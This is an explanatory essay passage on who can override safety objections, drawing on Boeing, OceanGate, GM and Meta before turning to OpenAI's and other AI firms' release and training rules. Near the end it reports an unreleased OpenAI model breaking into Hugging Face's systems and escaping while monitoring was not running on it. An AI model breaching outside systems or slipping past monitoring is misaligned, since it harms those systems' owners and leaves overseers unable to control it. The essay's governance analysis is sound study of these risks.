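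This weakens the argument that the threat of liability makes directors careful. They still had reasons to fear a lawsuit, including embarrassment and years of litigation. But if even a record settlement costs them none of their own money, their *L* is mostly damage to their reputation.

The settlement also changed how Boeing's board gets information. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, an account by the funds' lawyers, lists the terms. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer must report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee. At least three directors must know something about aviation, engineering or product safety. An ombudsperson will take safety concerns from employees for five years. Boeing's bylaws must keep the roles of chairman and chief executive separate. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million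 737 Max Settlement* adds that the chairman must be an independent director.

Several of these terms would have helped Pierson. He could have taken his concerns to the ombudsperson while he still worked at Renton, and his letter would have gone to a board that Muilenburg did not chair. The compulsory reports also deal with the fault at Blue Bell, where managers chose what the directors heard.

The ombudsperson is a weaker safeguard than the title suggests. Bloomberg Law quotes the filing's description of a "neutral third party" for employees who fear retaliation, but the ombudsperson reports to an executive, the chief aerospace safety officer. A complaint that this officer plays down may go no further. None of the listed terms requires board approval for a decision that a safety specialist opposes.

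### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, less than two years after Zurn approved the settlement, a door plug, the panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board reported that workers at Renton had opened the plug to allow a repair and that the plane had left the factory without the four bolts meant to secure the plug. Boeing required a record whenever workers removed such a part, but nobody made one, so nobody knew to inspect the plug afterwards. The investigators blamed Boeing for not giving its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

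This accident was much closer than either crash to what Pierson had feared in 2018. It also shows a limit of any system of reporting to a board. The directors' committee could have read every document the factory produced and learned nothing about this plug, because the first document was missing.

Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing after the MAX crashes. The review panel reported in February 2024, having done most of its work before the door plug failed. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture, and some of the employees it interviewed doubted that the reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. The new arrangements at the top may have prevented accidents, but they had evidently not yet convinced some employees lower down that they could raise concerns safely.

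### Comparing companies with and without safety committees

Comparing accident rates across many companies, with and without a board safety committee, would avoid relying on single cases. But a simple comparison could easily give the wrong answer, because companies often set up these committees after a disaster, as Boeing did in 2019 after the second crash.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Fifty accident-prone companies each have a 4% chance of a serious accident in a year, and 150 safer companies each have a 1% chance. A board safety committee cuts a company's risk by a quarter, and 40 of the accident-prone companies have one, but only 30 of the safer companies do.

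| | Companies | Expected accidents a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a committee | 70 | 1.4 | 2.0% |
| Without a committee | 130 | 1.6 | 1.2% |

The higher accident rate at companies with committees doesn't show that committees are dangerous. Comparing each company with its own past, on the other hand, makes committees look more effective than they are, because a company that sets one up after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, whatever the committee does.

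With only about three accidents a year among 200 companies, researchers would also need decades of data or a more common outcome to count, such as workplace injuries. But injury counts are a poor guide to the risk of disaster, as Texas City's focus on personal safety showed. A good committee may even raise the recorded injury rate at first by persuading people to report more of their injuries.

### OceanGate and the boss who would not stop

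At OceanGate, the safety objection reached the chief executive directly. The company, based in Washington State, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with an experimental carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018, David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report listing safety problems with the vessel. He objected, among other things, that the company had not properly scanned the hull for hidden flaws. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive, met Lochridge to discuss the report, and the company dismissed him within days. Lochridge complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him, and they settled before the end of the year.

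Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 with Rush and four other people aboard. OceanGate had by then replaced the hull that Lochridge inspected, but his complaint about how the company tested its hulls still mattered. The US Coast Guard's 2025 report called the deaths preventable. It blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and said the threat of dismissal at the company discouraged people from raising safety concerns. It also criticised the government's handling of Lochridge's complaint as a missed chance to step in early.

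Rush went down in Titan himself, so his *L* was about as large as a person's can be, and making him sign an override form would have added nothing. He appears to have believed that the hull was safe, and after he dismissed Lochridge he had one fewer person at the company to tell him otherwise. Inside the company, only the directors had enough power over Rush to stop the dives. To do so, they would have had to overrule a founder on a technical question, using a report by someone he had just fired.

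### Boards that hear and boards that decide

Blue Bell's case shows how hard it can be for directors to overrule a chief executive, even on a much smaller matter. After the outbreak, an investor rescued the company and put Bill Reimann on the board with five of its 15 votes. In February 2016 Reimann proposed that Paul Kruse, who was both chairman and chief executive, give up the chair. The board agreed, but after Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, it voted again and gave the chair back to him. Only Reimann and W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief, opposed the reversal.

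By then the directors knew about the deaths, the recall and the state of the plants, so they did not lack information. A board's strongest power is to replace the chief executive, but that power is much weaker if the directors think they can't manage without that person, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

Personal ties matter too. Rankin had started as an assistant to Kruse's father and owed his long career to the family, which had led a campaign to put his name on a college building. The lower court took his vote against Kruse as a sign of independence. Strine disagreed, reasoning that suing a friend is much harder than voting against him on how to run a board. Blocking a product launch is probably somewhere between the two in difficulty. A director may be independent enough to ask hard questions about a safety review but not to cancel the chief executive's most important project.

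A company can make this easier by changing what happens when the board does nothing. Boeing's directors could leave Pierson's letter unanswered and let the factory carry on. If Boeing's rules had required a board vote before a factory could raise its output over a senior manager's written safety objection, the directors might still have voted for 57 planes a month, and Muilenburg might have persuaded them to. But they would have had to hear the objection first, and the increase would have had to wait until they voted.

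## Whether paper trails deter managers or silence engineers

The minutes of a board vote can end up in court. The stockholder who sued Blue Bell's directors built much of the case from the board's minutes. The prospect of a trial is also the main argument for making managers sign their overrides, since a manager who expects a jury to read the form after an accident has more to lose by signing it. But engineers also know that juries read company documents, and they may respond by writing less.

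### What a memo cost General Motors

In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, a low-level engineer at General Motors (GM), estimated that fuel fires after crashes cost the company $2.40 per car. He assumed 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each, but added that it was impossible to put a value on human life. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, follow the memo through the courts. A GM lawyer found it in 1981 and wrote that Ivey's documents were potentially among the most damaging the company could ever have to produce. GM at first argued that Ivey's thinking was his own and not company policy. That defence failed in 1998, when the lawyer's comments came out in a Florida case. The next year a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people whose Chevrolet Malibu had caught fire in a crash, though the judge later reduced the damages.

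So a candid document can be very expensive for a company. It is less clear that the expense deters anyone, because the verdict came 26 years after the memo, and GM paid rather than the managers who had approved the fuel tanks. A company can try to avoid another such verdict by building safer tanks or by making sure that nobody writes another such memo.

The earlier table shows why the second option is tempting. The manager there stood to gain 10, and a signature raised the expected loss from 5 to 15. A manager who can proceed and leave the form blank faces an expected loss of 5 again, plus any loss from the missing form, and will still proceed if that added loss is below 5. Making the signature riskier doesn't help, since it only gives the manager more reason not to sign.

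### Words to avoid and notes not taken

GM's ignition-switch scandal is the best-documented case of people avoiding written records. In several of its small cars, the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. An engineer approved the switch in 2002, although it was far below GM's specification. GM did not begin the recall until February 2014, and by the summer of 2015 the deaths attributed to the switch had passed 100.

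After the recall, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, released a 2008 GM training document on how to write about safety problems. According to AP's *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*, it listed 68 words to avoid, including "safety" and "problem". The document warned that "defect" could be "regarded as a legal admission". Some of the advice was sensible. According to CNNMoney (2014), GM wanted employees to avoid "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", and to write instead that the windshield wipers ran for a few seconds and then quit for several minutes, a description that an engineer trying to fix them would also prefer. GM defended the training on these grounds in a statement quoted by Turley (2014), saying it encouraged employees "to be factual".

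But unlike "deathtrap", the words "defect" and "safety" have legal consequences. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with GM explains that a manufacturer has five working days to notify the regulator after deciding that a defect is related to safety. An engineer who avoids both words can describe a fault accurately without triggering that duty. GM was also avoiding damaging words before it wrote the list. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that the draft of a 2005 service bulletin on the ignition problem said the cars could "stall", and that GM removed the word before sending the bulletin to dealers and NHTSA.

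GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the ignition switch recall took so long. His report found that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. Valukas called the supposed instruction an urban myth. Many meetings left no clear record of who attended or what they decided, according to passages quoted in *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a review by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. Such a myth may be harder to correct than a written policy because it has no author who can withdraw it.

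Silence doesn't explain the original mistake, though. Valukas told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that GM's engineers knew about the stalls in 2004 and 2005 but didn't realise that the airbags would fail, so they argued about whether a repair was worth the money. GM had an escalation procedure, and in May 2004 a vice president told staff not to hesitate to use it for any problem they couldn't stop. But the engineers thought the stalls were only an inconvenience to customers, so they had no safety objection to escalate.

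The Center for Auto Safety rejected this account in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014). It argued that the report left out documents showing that senior managers had treated stalling as a safety defect, and that the report amounted to a defence against criminal charges. If the Center is right, GM's managers understood the danger much earlier than Valukas concluded.

### What the lawyers knew

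Lawyers can weaken a record without destroying anything. Courts generally let a company keep confidential legal advice secret, though not the underlying facts, which gives the company a reason to discuss its worst problems through lawyers. Managers can edit records too. A Google director reportedly altered a review that had advised against releasing the chatbot Bard.

At GM, the more serious problem was that a warning stayed among the lawyers. By 2011 outside counsel had told the company that it might face punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem for so many years, but GM took more than two more years to recall the cars. The warning may not have reached anyone who could act on it. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, lists among the report's criticisms that GM's lawyers failed to raise important safety issues with more senior attorneys. Mary Barra has said she knew nothing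 about the switch until the weeks before she became chief executive in January 2014. When the executive committee that decided on recalls met in December 2013, nobody told it about the deaths, and it postponed the decision.

A threat of damages can't raise a manager's *L* if the manager never hears about the threat. The GM case therefore doesn't prove that deterrence fails when people understand what they risk.

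Lawsuits also exposed the fault. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. For years GM's investigators couldn't work out why the later cars had far fewer accidents, and the engineer told them that the switch had never changed. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer compared old and new switches and found the difference. Fear of lawsuits had probably kept GM's employees from taking notes, but the recall might have come even later if nobody had sued.

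### Committees without a decision-maker

Even a complete record can fail to deter anyone if it has too many names on it. Valukas wrote that GM's ignition switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that the identity of any decision-maker was "impenetrable", according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). He concluded that everyone had responsibility for the problem, but "nobody took responsibility". Witnesses described a "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed each hand at somebody else, although Aerossurance notes that the investigators had no proof the attitude was common.

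GM's committees could reduce each member's *L* even more than the shared signatures in the earlier table did, because a member whose attendance nobody recorded could later deny being there. To raise *L*, a procedure needs to name one person who decides and list everyone else as an adviser.

### GM's reforms

GM dismissed 15 employees after the report, paid NHTSA a $35 million penalty, and in 2015 forfeited $900 million to settle criminal charges. NHTSA's order required GM to disavow parts of the 2008 training, strengthen its channel for reporting defects and enforce its ban on retaliation. It also barred GM from delaying a recall meeting on the grounds that it hasn't yet found a defect's cause. Most of the order ran for three years, but these obligations have no end date.

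One of Valukas's 90 recommendations would have employees certify each year that they had reported every safety concern. Aerossurance warned that a later inquiry could use the certificate against anyone who turned out to have known something. The signature would raise *L* for the engineer who notices a fault without affecting the manager who decides to accept it.

GM announced a record number of recalls in 2014, and a senator called this a good sign at a hearing that summer, according to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress. It probably was, but a company under monthly supervision has strong reason to recall cars, whatever its managers think. Jennings and Trautman were sceptical, pointing out that GM had already had a policy against retaliation, but that it was not clear whether the policy covered employees who questioned a car's design. The recalls show that more problems were being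 disclosed, but not that managers were overruling fewer engineers.

### Dissent for the record at Meta

GM had a sparse written record, but at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, staff objected in writing, the chief executive replied the same way, and lawyers later obtained the messages.

The first dispute was over face-altering filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. In 2019 Meta executives proposed banning them because of their possible effect on young users. Instagram's policy chief and a vice president of product design were among those in favour. A complaint by US states, summarised in The Hill's *Zuckerberg 'vetoed,' 'ignored' plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms*, says that Mark Zuckerberg was due to discuss the ban at a meeting in April 2020, but that the day before, the meeting was cancelled and he vetoed the proposal by email. According to the lawsuit, as reported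 by the news agency UNB, he said that there was "demand" for the filters and that he had seen "no data" that they did harm.

Zuckerberg defended the decision in February 2026, at the Los Angeles trial of a young woman's case against Meta and Google. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?*, reports that the plaintiff's lawyers brought up 18 experts consulted by Meta who had advised that the filters could harm teenage girls. Zuckerberg replied that removing them altogether would have been too "paternalistic". Meta had instead allowed other people's filters but agreed not to make or recommend any itself. One employee had told Zuckerberg by email that she respected and supported his call, but "for the record, I don't think it's the right call".

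Under NASA's rules, her objection would not have counted as a formal dissent requiring review, because she disagreed but supported the decision. Still, the exchange included most of what a written escalation procedure requires, with senior objectors, outside advice, a named decision-maker and written reasons. Zuckerberg went ahead anyway. He seems to have thought the evidence of harm was weak, and a paper trail has little effect on a manager who thinks that. The objectors may have won the compromise on making and recommending filters, which would be a real change to the original decision, though a smaller one than they wanted.

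A former executive for responsible innovation gave a harsher account of the same dispute to a Tennessee jury in August 2026. Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears* reports her testimony that Zuckerberg had frozen out her views on the filters. She also said Meta's employees generally meant well on safety.

The second dispute was about AI companions, chatbots that play a character. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were minors. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, also supported blocking them. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* takes these messages from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages that became public, but according to a colleague's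 summary from February 2024, he wanted fewer restrictions on companions.

The filing describes Zuckerberg as opposed to "explicit" chatbot conversations with minors, but also to parental controls. An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said New Mexico's account was inaccurate and relied on selected documents (IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*). A second-hand summary is weaker evidence than the email about filters. An executive who gives instructions aloud leaves a colleague to record them, and can later dispute the wording.

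### What the courts changed

On 6 August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm its platforms caused young people, according to AP's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The chatbot messages were only part of that case, and the sum doesn't show how much they mattered.

Twenty days later, during a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle with nearly all the states for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that $12 billion of this is guaranteed and the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The deal needed a judge's approval and did not resolve the claims of individuals and school districts. The next federal school-district trial was due in January 2027.

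The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists terms that remove access to cosmetic-procedure filters for users under 18, which is close to what Meta's executives had proposed in 2019, at least for teenagers. Their objections failed to get a ban in 2020 but may have helped to bring one about six years later by adding to the company's liability. Whether they did is uncertain, because the states also sued over addictive design, children's data and misleading statements, and no one has separated the effect of the filter emails from the rest. Connecticut's attorney general said that Meta settled because it knew the trial was "going poorly" (MLex (2026)), but he was one of the people suing it.

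Something similar happened with the chatbots. Around the time the New Mexico documents became public in January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built new parental controls, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters*. A trial was due the following month, so Meta may have been responding to the lawsuit more than to its staff.

The money probably won't deter the next override, because it is small relative to Meta's revenue and the company pays it, not the people who made the decisions. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. Even the full settlement equals about a month of that, or less than 1% of revenue a year when spread over ten years. The independent auditor may matter more. For five years, it can read Meta's internal documents and take concerns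 directly to the states, so managers can expect an outsider to see an objection within months instead of after a lawsuit. But the auditor covers only compliance with the settlement, and most of its recommendations do not bind Meta. Staff who know that an auditor reads their messages may also start to write as guardedly as GM's engineers did.

### Protecting the report, the file or the employee

One remedy is to promise that candid reports won't be used as evidence. Aviation has had a version of this since 1976. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule usually escapes a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. This works well for people reporting their own mistakes, but an engineer who objects to an override is reporting a manager's decision. Keeping the objection out of evidence would also protect the manager, because nobody could then prove in court that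 the manager had received the warning.

American hospitals have a narrower legal protection. A 2005 law keeps the reports they prepare for patient-safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but courts can still obtain patients' original medical records. A similar rule for overrides could protect an engineer's later analysis of what went wrong while leaving the original objection and the manager's signed answer available to courts. Engineers would still know when writing the objection that a jury might read it.

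Fixed retention rules address a different weakness, the loss or destruction of records. American accounting firms must keep their audit papers for seven years, and anyone who destroys documents to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. Seven years would have been too short for GM, which took 11 to recall its cars. More importantly, retention rules don't help when nobody took notes. GM needed a rule that a safety decision has no effect until somebody records it and names the person who made it. In the arithmetic above, such a rule raises the penalty for leaving the form blank above 5, because the manager can't go ahead without filling it in.

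Protecting employees who report has produced more visible results. The states' case against Meta began with an investigation that followed newspaper reports in 2021. Those reports were based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, took from the company, so they depended on both the written records and an employee willing to disclose them. In the car industry, a 2015 law lets NHTSA pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of large penalties, and in 2021 it paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer.

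Such rewards make an override more likely to become public, even if the company's lawyers have cleaned up the official file. But they work slowly. Haugen's disclosures came more than a year after Zuckerberg's veto, and teenagers could still use the filters for years after that. Of the three remedies, only a rule that nothing proceeds without a signed record would have applied before the decision took effect, and Zuckerberg could easily have complied with it, since he had put his veto in an email.

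## Who can overrule a safety review at AI companies

An email settled a dispute over beauty filters, but the companies that build the most capable AI models have published formal rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Twelve had done so by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's rules specify who may go ahead without whose agreement.

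### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the safety review to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group deals only with risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework in 2025, so objections about it have to go through other channels.

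Before a covered release, staff run automated tests and send the group a report on what the model can do. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to design a pathogen as deadly as the worst known ones.

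For a model at either level, staff write a second report listing the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which builds some concern for the schedule into the safety review.

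At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee accepts any residual risk and makes the final decision about release, and may do so without the safety review group's participation. OpenAI has said that the group has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

The Safety Advisory Group lacks both the separate funding that NASA's technical authorities have and their power to withhold concurrence. It is close to the weakest position in Freeman and Rossi's ranking, an adviser whom the decision-maker may consult.

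### What an override would leave on paper

OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, along with its decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An OpenAI engineer could therefore find out that the group had advised against a release that went ahead anyway. By contrast, Lucas, the director of Marshall, read Thiokol's fax without learning that its engineers still objected.

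The framework requires much less documentation from the chief executive than from the group. It does not require the chief executive to write down reasons for rejecting the group's advice or to tell the board about the rejection. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, redacted where necessary, but it could explain a release without mentioning that the group opposed it.

An override might not break the rules. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group assesses whether they do, but the chief executive has the final say and can overrule the group by concluding that the safeguards are good enough. An employee who wanted to report a violation would then have trouble naming a rule that the override broke.

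If another company releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, which it doesn't have to do when its chief executive decides, against the group's advice, that a model meets the existing standard.

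OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and Europe, partly fills the gap. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model to the dangers covered. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if its residual risk is above acceptable levels. If OpenAI finds the risk acceptable, it documents its justification, which is informed by the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate".

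OpenAI must write this justification for every covered model, even when nobody objects, which avoids a common weakness of escalation procedures. But the document is an argument for going ahead, and its author doesn't have to record that the group disagreed or answer the group's reasons. OpenAI refers readers back to the older framework for who decides. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

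The justification must also state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it, which may be the most useful part. If the shuttle's engineers had written that their approval depended on O-ring erosion staying within their calculated limit, the approval would have lapsed the first time a ring exceeded that limit, and someone would have had to argue for a new approval from the beginning.

### A halt that OpenAI can lift

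The strictest rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

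On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its then-unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyberattack abilities. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued under tighter security, but much of the rest stayed paused.

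According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework, most of which dates from 2023. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by early December. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, still using the existing framework.

No one outside OpenAI has to approve lifting the halt, so it is not a hard stop in the sense used here. The framework does not specify who must approve the new safeguards or where OpenAI must publish them. If OpenAI wants to continue, it can therefore declare that it has met the condition for doing so.

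Even so, the rule may have had an effect. OpenAI said the added security caused "great cost and delays" to its research, which a company would be unlikely to accept voluntarily if it regarded the threshold as a formality. But the breach at Hugging Face explains the added security equally well, since it had just shown what such a model could do.

The breach also exposed a problem with the trigger. According to OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model. If a company applies its strictest rules only to models it already considers dangerous, a mistake about *p* prevents it from using the procedure that might have corrected the mistake.

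### Vetoes over training

OpenAI proposed much stronger rules for training than it has for release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The ideal is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear engineers write. OpenAI conceded that it could not yet match their rigour.

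*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest description of the approval process. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. A second team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The documents go to several senior reviewers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews, and auditors and the board's safety committee get access to the safety case.

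The compulsory dissent report is a good way to counter silence, which affected both Thiokol and the NRC, because an engineer assigned to object takes less personal risk. But an assigned critic may not believe the criticism, and may go easy on colleagues whose goodwill they will soon need.

The vetoes would require reviewers to actually agree to a release, and OpenAI's chief executive does not currently need their agreement. But the reviewers all work for the chief executive, and some of them run the research they are reviewing. The head of safety is the most likely to refuse, so it matters whom that person answers to. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 the previous head of safety left and OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice president. NASA did the opposite after the Columbia accident, separating its technical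 authorities from the projects they check.

OpenAI's preparedness team prepares the reviews. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says it remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. A reorganisation of this kind can greatly weaken a safety review without anyone overriding it.

The guidelines also say that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it in time, which is the nearest thing OpenAI has to a hard stop. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August, the system paged the safety, security and research teams, who were "expected to pause" the activity themselves unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An automatic pause is harder to ignore, but someone can prevent it by acknowledging the alert, which is much easier than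 showing that the alert is false. The two rules would work best together, with the run pausing automatically unless someone has ruled out the danger.

| Decision at OpenAI | What it takes to go ahead | Written reasons | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The chief executive's approval, normally after the group's advice | The group's reasons, but none for rejecting them | Notice at most |
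| Accepting residual risk under the May 2026 framework | A finding that the risk is acceptable | Yes, for every covered model | Justification |
| Developing a Critical model | Safeguards that OpenAI itself has specified | No separate rule | A halt the company can lift |
| Frontier training under the September 2026 guidelines | No veto from any senior reviewer | Safety case, dissent report and reply | Agreement |
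| Training after a high-priority alert | Someone acknowledges the alert in time | No separate rule | Close to a hard stop |

The training rules were still guidelines in September, and OpenAI said it was putting them into practice and expected to change them. If OpenAI adopts them as described, any one of several executives will be able to stop a model's training, but none of them will be able to stop its release. Vetoes over release are more important for resisting commercial pressure, which is usually greatest when a finished product is ready to earn money. Vetoes over training are also justified, because a model can escape before it is released, as OpenAI had just learned.

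### The board committee's power

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, describes safety and security as the narrow area where "total nonprofit control survived".

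This is a much stronger power than the "visibility into processes" that the Preparedness Framework gives the committee. The committee owes its legal duty to a nonprofit, so in principle its *G* is small. But a release goes ahead unless the committee chooses to use its power, just as Boeing's production line kept running while the directors had Pierson's letter. The framework does not require the chief executive to report an override to the committee, so its members may learn about one too late, or from an employee.

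OpenAI could fix this without giving anyone a new veto by delaying any release that goes against the group's advice until the committee has received that advice and the chief executive's signed reasons. British ministers already follow a similar rule when they spend money against an official's warning.

### Whether the chief executive should have the last word

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called for OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The earlier evidence supports this proposal. Hard stops changed far more medical orders than requiring written reasons did, and a chief executive who expects a release to bring in billions has a much larger *G* than a doctor.

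Leaving the decision with the chief executive has some advantages. Having a single named decision-maker avoids the unclear responsibility of GM's committees, and reviewers with a veto may use it too often. Acting alone can also serve safety, because a chief executive can withdraw a dangerous model immediately instead of waiting for a panel to meet.

That last argument, however, supports only the chief executive's power to be more cautious than the group. OpenAI could let its chief executive use that power at any time, but require the group's agreement to be less cautious. Hospitals and reactors have similar arrangements, where many people can stop the work but few can restart it.

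Making the group's advice binding would also achieve less than it appears to if the chief executive still appointed the members every year and chose the chair, who has the final word. The chief executive could get a different answer by appointing different people, and outsiders are less likely to notice pressure on appointments than pressure on the decision itself. For a binding vote to work, the board would need to appoint the members for longer terms and be the only body able to remove them.

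*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. The comparison supports outside control over the owner, since a reactor can't run without a licence. But an outside regulator can also yield to the owner's schedule, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

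### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's rivals have also kept the final decision inside the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied on approval from both the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If the officer can refuse in practice, the chief executive needs the officer's agreement and can't just notify them, although the officer also works for the company. Anthropic weakened another part of the policy in February 2026, when the third version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The company now relies more on regularly publishing reports about its models' risks, which is a form of justification.

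After OpenAI's pause in August, Anthropic argued that its commitment to scaling safely hadn't changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but without a rule that forces a pause, the people who stand to lose from pausing are the ones who judge whether it is needed.

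The other three companies gave less detail in the policies they published in 2025. Google DeepMind assigned the decision to internal governance councils. Meta left it to senior decision-makers, who would consider findings from internal and outside experts. xAI said it intended to name "risk owners" for particular dangers. None of the three set out a separate procedure for overriding a safety review, so an override could be as informal as Zuckerberg's email.

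### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which would add little to *L* for a company of OpenAI's size. Each company writes its own framework, so if the framework gives the chief executive the last word, the chief executive can override a safety review without breaking the law. The law therefore gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks loose.

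The law's rules on employees may do more. A large developer must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and must pass the reports and its responses to its directors at least once a quarter. Pierson's warning took eight months to reach Boeing's board. Quarterly reporting is still slow when a company releases a major model about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues estimated, but directors would no longer depend on each manager's willingness to pass a warning up.

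New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of the 15 days California usually allows. Neither state requires an independent person to approve a release, so both laws are near the notice end of the scale.

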